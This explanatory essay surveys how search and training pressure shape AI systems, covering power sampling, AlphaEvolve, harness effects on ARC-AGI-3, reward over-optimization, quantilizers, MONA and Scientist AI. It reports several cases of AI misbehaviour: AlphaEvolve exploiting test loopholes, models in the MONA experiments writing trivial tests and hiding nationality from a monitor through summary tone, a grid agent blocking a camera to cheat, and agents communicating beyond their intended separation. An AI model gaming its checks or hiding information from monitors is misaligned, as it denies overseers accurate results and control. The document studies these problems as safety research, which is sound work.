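Karan and Du's headline result is a 25-point gain on MATH-500, but lowering the temperature produces 19 of those points with no extra computation. Their programming comparison also favors power sampling, because the reinforcement learning it was compared with used only mathematics problems. That training made the baseline easy to beat for another model, Phi-3.5-mini, by lowering its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

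Zhang and colleagues confirmed that power sampling has a small benefit on MATH-500, two to four points for three models, but found no consistent benefit on the harder AIME problems. Long answers seem to be part of the problem, because the share of AIME attempts that ended without a final answer rose from 12% to 22% under power sampling, and more attempts got stuck in repetition. A better sampler may help more. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) describes several rewriting processes that run side by side and exchange answers. This method beat a single process with the same amount of computing in all eight comparisons, with the largest gains on AIME. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy to the original method at 7 to 40 times the speed. But extra rewriting stops helping quite soon. In *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026), going from ten to twelve rewrites per block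 changed the accuracy of three models by between −0.6 and +0.1 points.

Power sampling can make a majority vote less accurate. Developers often draw several solutions and take the most common final answer. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) found that switching to power sampling before the vote lowered scores in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. For example, three routes to the right answer might have a probability of 0.2 each, and one route to a wrong answer 0.3. The right answer then wins the vote by 60% to 30%. If power sampling raises each route's probability to the fourth power, the wrong answer gets about 63% of the total and wins instead.

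Power sampling applies very little selection during use. A typical MATH-500 answer involves about 40 choices between two versions, or at most 40 bits of selection. It works only because pretraining made the model's probabilities a fair guide to correctness. With a network of random weights, the same procedure would produce only higher-probability nonsense, no matter how long it ran.

Prompts raise the same issue. After reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues' model nearly always began its AIME solutions with the word "Alright". When they made the base model begin with that word and write the rest itself, its score rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. Picking one word from a vocabulary of around 150,000 tokens takes only about 17 bits of information, and using it takes no extra computation. But they knew which word to try because the model trained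 with reinforcement learning already used it.

### Evolving programs with AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve gets much further than power sampling because it has an outside test. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it improves a computer program:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that runs any version of the program and returns a score.
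2. The software draws an earlier version from its database, along with other versions that did well, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, makes most of the proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro makes occasional better ones.
4. The software runs the new version on easy tests, then on harder ones if it passes.
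5. It adds the result to the database, which keeps a varied collection of good programs as well as the current best, and the loop starts again.

This is Dawkins's procedure with a language model in place of random copying errors. Most random changes to a program break it, but a model trained on a lot of code can generate changes that make sense.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, which had been the fewest for any method that also speeds up the multiplication of larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found the new method by making 15 successive changes to improve a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent. It also matched the best known constructions on about 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and beat them on about 20%. At Google, it found a better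 way to schedule work in data centres and a simpler design for part of a chip. The approach doesn't depend on Google's own software, since *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source counterpart, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

Comparing AlphaEvolve with its predecessor, FunSearch, suggests that training and run-time search can partly replace each other. FunSearch used small language models and needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve uses strong ones and needs thousands. FunSearch still made new mathematical discoveries, which is the best evidence here that a modestly trained model can achieve a lot with enough search. However, FunSearch could change only 10 to 20 lines of a program and needed a test that ran in minutes. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and has better prompts, so the stronger models don't account for all of the drop in proposals.

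*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compared models more directly on one problem. A cheap model needed about twice as many proposals as one that cost 15 to 30 times as much, so repeated runs with the cheap model were better value, and they beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. More search can evidently make up for a weaker model on some problems, but not on all problems within a practical budget.

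### What a reliable test takes

AlphaEvolve's selection is only as good as its test. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and saw it exploit loopholes. For instance, some problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but a test could check only certain points, so a function could pass without being positive between them. Bad scoring can also leave the search without guidance. One problem is to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. Counting the pairs that touch gives no credit for near misses, so Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between cylinders instead, and the search went faster.

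People supply a lot of selection in this way, even though they never change the model's weights. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but mathematics has unusually clear scores. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

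A small hint can greatly improve a search. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for the smallest possible set of points with a certain property in a grid of q² points. Without help, it found sets that left out a number of points growing only like q log q. They then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, without saying how. Its results improved at once, and it eventually found several such sets. The hint included only how good an answer was possible, but someone had to prove that before the hint could be given.

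Run-time search is also less useful to an agent acting in the world, which in Demski's terms has to control events rather than select among candidates. AlphaEvolve can try ten thousand bad programs in a sandbox and lose only computing time. A company that tested business strategies this way would go bankrupt long before it had tried that many. It could search in a simulation instead, but the simulation's accuracy would then limit the quality of the result.

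### The software around GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much an agent's software can matter even without a wide search. It is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything is a poor strategy.

In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organization that makes the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs, rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

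| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can keep notes it writes for itself between requests, but it loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's reasoning between requests, though outsiders can't read it, and summarizes a long conversation when space runs short.

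OpenAI had described the effect of these features two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness made its older model GPT-5.6 Sol work out the game again before every action, and dropped the oldest moves from the model's input as the record grew. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it generated about a sixth as much text.

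The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% isn't good evidence that software can replace training. OpenAI says it trains its models with these same features, so the Standard harness removes something Astra had learned to rely on. The extra points didn't come from more search either, since the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved with both harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two features switched on. The public games differ from the ones in the table, but most of the gap between the two models' scores probably comes from how OpenAI trained them.

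Comparing scores from different harnesses also exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

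A third harness let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, and later added programs for combat, for moving guards, and for checking its predictions against what happened. Astra is a heavily trained model, and developers who start with a weaker one would have to write more of these search tools themselves.

### Engineers as part of the selection

Writing a harness is also a selection process. Engineers try a prompt, a memory system or a set of tools, run the agent on a benchmark, and keep the change if the score goes up. OpenAI notes that commercial developers tune their harnesses to each model's features and quirks. A team that tested 1,000 unrelated designs and kept the best would apply about ten bits of selection that don't appear in the record of the model's training, and a team that built on each success could apply far more.

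Strands Agents reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Strands harness, against 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The vendor's own figure deserves some caution, because engineers who can replay a set of games may end up building a harness that suits those games. *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports that one winner of ARC Prize's competition for ARC-AGI-3 agents found that scores on the public games were a poor guide to the leaderboard. That winner's best run had all of the agent's extra machinery switched off.

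Reporting only the best of several results can also raise a published score without improving the agent. TNW reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call repeating a test under different conditions until the score goes up "benchmaxxing". Astra's 99.9%, for example, is the best of six effort settings, though this matters little here because the worst setting scored 96.7%.

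For Yudkowsky's thesis, it matters which part of the system the selection acts on. Engineers who improve a harness against hundreds of tasks put the whole agent under general pressure, so the thesis applies even if the model's weights are frozen. Choosing the best of a thousand answers doesn't change the agent, so any circular preferences its model had will remain for the next problem. When AlphaEvolve finds a loophole, the model behind it doesn't become more inclined to cheat, though it might if a developer rewarded the same trick in reinforcement learning. Run-time search can therefore produce strongly optimized results without putting the agent under more pressure. That benefit disappears if developers later train a model on the winning answers.

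### Drexler's many services

Eric Drexler argued in 2025 that AI systems need not have drives of their own. His earlier *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed a more radical way to do without a general agent, called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. A large enough collection of services could do everything people expect of a general agent, even if no single service had wide abilities or goals beyond its own task.

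A fixed collection of services would not cover the new tasks that keep turning up. In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler briefly answers that AI systems come from research and development, which is itself a set of tasks to automate. Some services would collect data, some would design and train new systems, and some would test them. When a new task appeared, these services would build another service to handle it. In a talk published by EA Global (2018), Drexler said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI", artificial general intelligence. People could still order agents as products from such a system, but the system wouldn't need agents to improve.

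CAIS would put strong optimization pressure on each service to do its own task, but wouldn't pressure any one service to succeed at a wide range of tasks. That would make it the most interesting counterexample to the accessible-route argument so far, if a collection of services counts as an agent. Its weak point is the development process, which must succeed at an enormous variety of tasks to build a good service for any task. Builders would probably have to select the process for that breadth. The process might consist of many narrow parts, but somebody would still have to optimize how they work together.

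Some practice since 2025 looks like Drexler's proposal. In one case, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find a mathematical construction, Deep Think to prove that it worked, and AlphaProof to turn the proof into a form that a computer could check. Each system did a bounded job, and none had to pursue a distant goal. In the harder four-dimensional cases, the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked them by hand. TNW reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have also begun to sell harnesses separately from their models.

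But the central part of these systems is nearly always a general model. AlphaEvolve can work on both matrix multiplication and data centres because the Gemini models behind it already know about them, and it works better with better models. The K2-Horizon team did train specialist models, but only to merge them into one. Giving one broadly trained model a new prompt is cheaper than collecting data and training a specialist for every job, and knowledge from one field often helps in another.

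So developers divide work as Drexler proposed, but not among narrow systems. They split a project into proposing, testing and checking, and then often give several of those jobs to copies of the same model. This may keep some of the safety benefits he had in mind, since people can inspect what passes between the parts and limit what each may do. But the 1,200 OpenAI agents that found a way to communicate in July were also meant to work separately, and general models have more ways to cooperate than systems that only translate or design circuits.

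## Optimizing less: quantilizers and short-sighted training

Developers could keep a general model and the training and search that make it useful, but limit how hard or how far ahead the training and search optimize. The main reason to do so is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A hospital that has to cut its waiting times can hire more nurses, or it can keep patients outside in ambulances, where the clock hasn't started. It may only hire nurses under mild pressure, but start holding patients in ambulances too if the pressure is strong. If scores diverge from what developers intend only under strong optimization, developers could stop early and keep most of the benefit.

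### Over-optimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then optimize a language model for the reward model's score, which is a proxy for what people want. Checking the proxy against people at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the people with a large reward model with six billion weights. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller proxy models. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and used the large model to measure how good the answers really were.

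The true score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true gain R followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For example, if the best results came from picking the best of 55 answers (3 nats), picking the best of about 440,000 (12 nats) would wipe out the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

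Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons gave better true scores. A larger language model did not over-optimize sooner, although one might expect it to be better at exploiting the proxy's mistakes. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in the true score. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score, each point gained on the proxy raises the true score by half a point on average, so more selection still helps. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as one that becomes very large on unusual answers.

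Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences. The study used GPT-4's judgments as a substitute for the true score.

### When a KL penalty fails

Developers commonly limit over-optimization with a KL penalty. Instead of the expected reward E[U] alone, training maximizes

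E[U] − β · KL

so the model has to earn enough extra reward to justify moving away from where it started. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early. It didn't improve the true score at any given distance.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors, though rare, are far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose that once in a trillion tries the base model writes an answer that the reward model overrates by a million points, and that training raises this to once in 100,000 tries. The average reward rises by about ten points, but the answers are no better on average than the base model's. The model behaves exactly as before nearly all the time, so the KL divergence is under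 0.0002 nats and the penalty is tiny. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, making million-point errors this common would require a KL divergence of about five million nats.

The proof shows that such a model exists, not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but using the best one 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit. Real errors probably aren't independent of quality, though, and future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

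A bounded reward prevents any answer from earning an extreme score, such as a million points. The correct-or-incorrect rewards used to train reasoning models are bounded, but they still allow ordinary reward hacking.

### Looking for the breaking point

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can know in advance how much optimization is too much. A trained model never fully satisfies its objective, because the network is finite, the data are limited and training stops short of the optimum. The objective also only approximates what the developers want. Recent theorems suggest that strong optimization keeps helping if the goal has a heavier tail than the gap between score and goal, but can become useless or harmful if the gap has the heavier tail. Finding out which tail is heavier would require a formula for the goal, and a developer who had one wouldn't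 need a proxy. Maier and colleagues therefore call for a firm limit on optimization, either by stopping training early with a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity.

If nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can tell whether a safety margin sets the limit too late or needlessly early. Developers could also compare the score with careful human judgements during training, and may notice a problem that they couldn't predict. Maier and colleagues think this is too risky for highly capable agents, which might resist correction by the time a problem is noticed. The concern about resistance relies on the disputed idea of instrumental convergence.

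One part of the breaking point does seem to be predictable. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simple model that the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence allowed, in nats, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread in true quality. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), the comparisons can't support any further gain, and more optimization risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. If every answer were relevant, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would only double the useful KL divergence and raise the possible gain by about 40%. The predicted growth fitted the experiments well, with a 70-billion-weight model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons.

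This improves on choosing the limit by trial and error, but it doesn't resolve the problem Maier and colleagues raise. The formula assumes that quality is normally distributed and that the comparisons reflect true quality apart from random noise. Developers can use it to work out when they have used up their data, but not to detect whether their labellers consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones.

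Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue for limiting an agent's capabilities. They study objectives that depend only on outcomes, and prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective of this kind tends to cause a catastrophe. Avoiding this would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. Incompetent agents are safe in their model. A robot with an untrained network would just fall over, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective might rearrange the whole world. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes, though the right amount is again hard to find.

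Their argument assumes that the agent finds the best policy for its objective and that the objective depends only on outcomes. Quantilizers don't search for the best policy, and short-sighted training doesn't reward actions for their eventual outcomes.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts with a baseline distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely they are. It ranks these actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q. An agent told to make as much money as possible on the stock market might cause a crash, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose from the best 1% of what a human trader might do.

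The safety guarantee takes two lines to derive. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the baseline. The quantilizer gives each action in the top fraction a probability of γ(a)/q and every other action zero, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a)

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability. The sum on the right is the baseline's expected harm. Nothing in the derivation depends on how the agent ranks its actions, so the guarantee holds even if the utility function is badly wrong. This makes it much more robust than a KL penalty, which limits the average of the logarithm of the change in probability but lets a rare action become vastly more common. In the heavy-tailed example, training made the overrated answer ten million times as frequent at almost no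 cost. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make it at most 100 times as frequent, or once in ten billion tries.

The same limit applies to success. The table shows what happens to a feat that the baseline achieves once in a billion tries:

| Fraction q | Bits of selection | Most that expected harm can grow | Best possible rate for the feat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 0 | no growth | 1 in a billion |
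| 0.1 | 3.3 | 10 times | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 100 times | 1 in 10 million |
| One in a million | 19.9 | a million times | 1 in 1,000 |
| One in a billion | 29.9 | a billion times | every time |

A quantilizer that reliably achieved the feat would therefore need about 30 bits of selection, and its guarantee would allow up to a billion times the baseline's harm. To be sure that the risk of a disaster stayed below 1%, the builders would have to know that the baseline causes a disaster less than once in 100 billion tries. They couldn't establish that by testing. The real risk may be much lower than the limit, because harm grows by the full factor only if all the harmful actions rank near the top. But builders who knew how harmful actions ranked would have less need for a quantilizer.

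Taylor also proved that quantilizing gets the most utility for any given limit on how much likelier an action may become than under the baseline, as *When to use quantilization* explains. So a builder who knows only that the baseline is fairly safe can't get more capability without accepting a weaker guarantee.

### Building one

*Explained simply quantilizers* suggests best-of-n as an easy approximation of a quantilizer, which has nearly the same guarantee. With 100 draws from the baseline, no action is more than 100 times as likely to be chosen as it is to come up in a single draw. The chosen action is at the 99.0th percentile on average, compared with the 99.5th for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Developers who pick the best of 100 answers therefore already limit the growth in harm to a factor of 100.

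With q = 0.01, a quantilizer needs about 100 candidates per decision, which is reasonable. With q at one in a billion, it would need a billion. At 10,000 tokens per candidate, each decision would take ten trillion tokens, about two-thirds as many as the largest K2-Horizon model's pretraining. A developer would want to train a network to produce such choices directly, but training doesn't automatically enforce a limit on every action. A post in Forethought's newsletter, by someone who has proposed risk-averse AI systems, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

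Repeated decisions are a more basic difficulty, and MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In the chess example, three of 30 legal moves were good enough for a grandmaster. A quantilizer that started from random moves, used q = 0.1 and ranked moves perfectly would always play one of those three. That is only 3.3 bits per move, but it adds up to 133 bits over 40 moves, making the resulting games 10^40 times as likely as under random play. A harm that takes a long series of individually ordinary actions could become more likely by the same factor. Having the agent choose a whole plan at once would restore the guarantee for that plan, but the agent would then have only 6.6 bits for the entire task.

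The baseline also has to stay trustworthy. A common objection to agents that aim for "good enough" is that they might build a maximizer to do the work. MIRI's answer is that a quantilizer will rarely do so if this would be very unusual under its baseline. That is less reassuring now than it was in 2015, because people hand tasks to AI agents every day and a baseline may no longer make such delegation unusual.

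The origin of the baseline matters most for Yudkowsky's thesis. A quantilizer adds a few bits of optimization per decision to what the baseline can do, and strong selection has already shaped baselines such as human behaviour and language models. A quantilizer that started from an unoptimized baseline and made only one choice would be safe but nearly useless.

### Rewarding promise instead of results

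Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a limit on how far ahead training reaches. The name is short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the team worked at Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training reinforces an action according to its own reward plus all the rewards that come later in the episode. MONA uses only the reward for that step, plus an overseer's approval:

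- ordinary reinforcement learning: r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …
- MONA: r₁ + approval of the first action

The overseer estimates how useful an action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing the outcome. The agent can therefore learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look promising to the overseer. If an early action makes a later cheat possible, the cheat's success doesn't reinforce that action.

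Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, giving both the same rewards.

In the programming environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a problem and then code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the code easy to write. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote code that did better on the separate tests.

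The loan environment tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. Gemini summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the monitor did not detect this. In one example, a woman earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model described her finances as sound when she was Welsh, but wrote that she had very little disposable income when she was English. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

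This result depends less on the monitor than it appears to. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, and the results were much the same. The model already tended to leave nationality out, so MONA mostly had to avoid teaching it a new behavior.

The third environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the camera would then end the episode. But the agent could block the camera with a box, then push both boxes in and score twice. Agents with longer horizons learned to do this, but agents trained to look only one step ahead didn't. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, though, some horizons gave good performance without cheating.

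The approval has to be a prediction. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task, the model learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the copy. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected answer to each test.

### What short-sightedness costs

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning "almost by definition". Their experiments don show how much useful ability agents would lose, because they designed the environments so that the extra reward came from cheating. Go gives a better idea of the loss. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would have trained AlphaGo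 not to play it. MONA could still produce superhuman agents, since people can often recognize a good plan they wouldn't have thought of, but it would struggle to find plans that nobody can tell are good until they work.

MONA limits how far ahead training optimizes more than how strongly it optimizes. The overseer scores every step, so training can receive more information than it would from a single result at the end, and developers can apply MONA to as many kinds of task as they like. An agent trained this way would still have undergone strong and general selection, but for doing what looks wise to its overseer.

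That feedback is expensive if people provide it. K2-Horizon's office-work training used 2,048 attempts per update. At 20 turns per attempt, MONA would need about 41,000 judgements per update instead of 2,048 grades. A language model could provide the judgements cheaply, but they would be another proxy, and the agent would have a reason to make bad actions sound promising.

### Changing the order of training

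Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has proposed reducing the pressure toward agency without reducing the total amount of training. He hypothesizes that environments that demand a lot of agency may be necessary mainly early in training. Once a system is reasonably intelligent, developers could move it to safer kinds of training, such as tasks with limited goals, without slowing its progress much. Most of its ability would then develop under less pressure to pursue large-scale goals.

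Ngo noted that language model developers do the opposite, starting with limited tasks and moving on to larger ones. Next-token prediction uses most of the computing power and puts little direct pressure on a model to get results. But the pressure toward agency comes at the end of training, when the model is most capable.

The main uncertainty is whether later training would undo what earlier training had produced. Training changes what affects the score, so far-reaching goals acquired in the first stage could survive if they didn't hurt the system's performance on limited tasks. Ngo also considered removing the parts of a network responsible for its motivations before the second stage, but he wasn't confident that this would be useful. Farquhar and colleagues cite his 2020 warning that a system given short-sighted training might still learn to optimize internally.

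### Whether a cap would last

KL penalties are already accessible because they take little compute and are in common use. Best-of-n is also accessible, but developers use it to improve answers and are free to raise n. MONA would be practical where a language model can judge each step, but Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025 because those systems were too weak to justify the possible loss of performance. DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero and *K2-Horizon* both describe rewards for finished attempts, not MONA. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI uses MONA.

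Competition discourages developers from adopting any cap that makes a system noticeably less capable. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* considers a developer who uses the best algorithms but trains only in the environments a safety scheme calls for. If rivals get smarter systems from richer environments, this developer may fall behind. A developer who instead builds the most capable system first and then fits it into the scheme runs the risk that the system has already acquired goals the scheme was meant to prevent.

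These caps are also easy to remove. A developer can make a quantilizer more powerful just by lowering q, and MONA has a setting for how many future steps training takes into account. In the camera environment, a somewhat longer horizon often improved performance before it led to cheating. A company under pressure could therefore relax its cap a little at a time and see better results at each stage, until a higher score no longer meant that the agent was doing the task better.

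OpenAI's response to the incidents of 2026 suggests which safety measures a leading developer will accept. It accepted extensive monitoring, but its pauses in training lasted only weeks. A cap on optimization, unlike spending on extra computing, makes the finished model weaker. Governments could impose a cap on everyone, but *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that international limits could concentrate power in a few hands, and that unwise ones could give up ground to authoritarian regimes.

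## Predictors that have no goals: the Scientist AI proposal

Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, wants to keep optimization strong rather than cap it, but aim it at truth instead of results. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true. Its training would never reward it for making anything happen.

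### Explanations and probabilities

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, stated as causes and effects in ordinary language or mathematics. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is right. Ideally both follow Bayes' rule, which weighs each theory by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it predicts the data:

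P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

The sum includes all the theories, so the system doesn't have to rely on the most likely one alone. Suppose a theory with 90% probability implies that mixing two substances is harmless, while a rival theory with 10% probability implies that it causes an explosion. A system that used only the most likely theory would classify the mixture as safe, whereas Scientist AI would estimate a 10% chance of an explosion.

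People lie, joke and make mistakes when they write, so a language model trained to predict their writing learns to predict false statements as well as true ones. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes converting most of the training text into records of who said what. One example is a record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true even though the claim isn't. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would enter the data as plain facts.

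During training, Scientist AI would have to explain why people made each claim, always considering the possibility that the claim is true. Suppose a thousand web pages recommend a pill for baldness. A language model can reduce its loss by learning to write the next advertisement. Scientist AI would have to compare explanations for the pages, such as that the pill works or that its maker paid for them. A user could then ask whether the pill works, rather than what people would say about it.

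### The training plan

In the short-term version of the 2025 proposal, developers would adapt an existing language model to write brief explanations and estimate risks. In the long-term version, they would train a new model from random weights, because a model trained to imitate people may have picked up human drives such as self-preservation.

Nobody can calculate exact Bayesian probabilities for most questions, so a neural network has to approximate them. Training can still reveal the network's errors, because correct probabilities must be consistent. For example, the probability of "A and B" must equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A. The developers could generate as many practice questions as they liked from the world model's theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect computing power, not the amount of data, to limit the network's accuracy.

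Bengio and colleagues also expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because the training objective has only one best answer to each question and more training brings the network closer to it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, too much optimization against reward models made the answers worse. But the best answer is only the one the data support. If the data are misleading or the network misunderstands a sentence, more computing power won't correct the error.

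The safety case depends most on a rule called consequence invariance, under which training must never reward, penalize or select a version of the system because of what its answers cause. The dataset stays fixed during a training run. If people act on a prediction, developers may add the outcome to the data for a later system, but may not use it to choose between versions of the current one. The system can therefore learn that a particular forecast would start a bank run, but training gives it no reason to prefer either outcome.

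### Why its designers expect no goals

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. They think an AI needs all three to escape human control, so they want to maximize intelligence, restrict the system's actions to giving probabilities, and leave out goals. A chess program like AlphaZero has a goal in the sense that it is trained to win, whereas a system trained only to match the evidence has no such preference about what happens.

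The Scientist AI proposal gives several reasons why a goal shouldn't appear unintentionally. Each question has a single correct answer, so the system can't choose between answers based on their effects. It also starts fresh with every question, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next. Finally, a theory with a hidden agenda would need a longer description. Each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, so ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less likely.

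Self-fulfilling predictions are a gap in this argument. Suppose forecasting a 90% chance that a bank will fail would frighten depositors enough to make 90% correct, while forecasting 5% would reassure them enough to make 5% correct. An accurate system could give either forecast, and its choice would strongly affect whether the bank fails. The 2025 proposal suggests asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In the 2026 version, ordinary software chooses between such forecasts by written rules that people can inspect, such as picking the one with the lower predicted harm.

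The 2026 paper also defines consequence invariance mathematically. Roughly, if two possible futures are mirror images and equally likely beforehand, the system must treat them alike. Bengio and colleagues apply this to a number that moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the system's predictions. The definition excludes a system that always steers the number toward +5, because it would treat −5 differently, but allows one that always steers the number toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even a system that met the definition perfectly could therefore push the world toward some outcomes.

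### A check on agents

Bengio expects companies to build agents anyway, so he also proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail, which checks an agent's actions before they take effect:

1. The world model lists plausible interpretations of a safety rule, such as "do not harm the customer".
2. The inference machine estimates the probability that the proposed action would break the rule under at least one of them.
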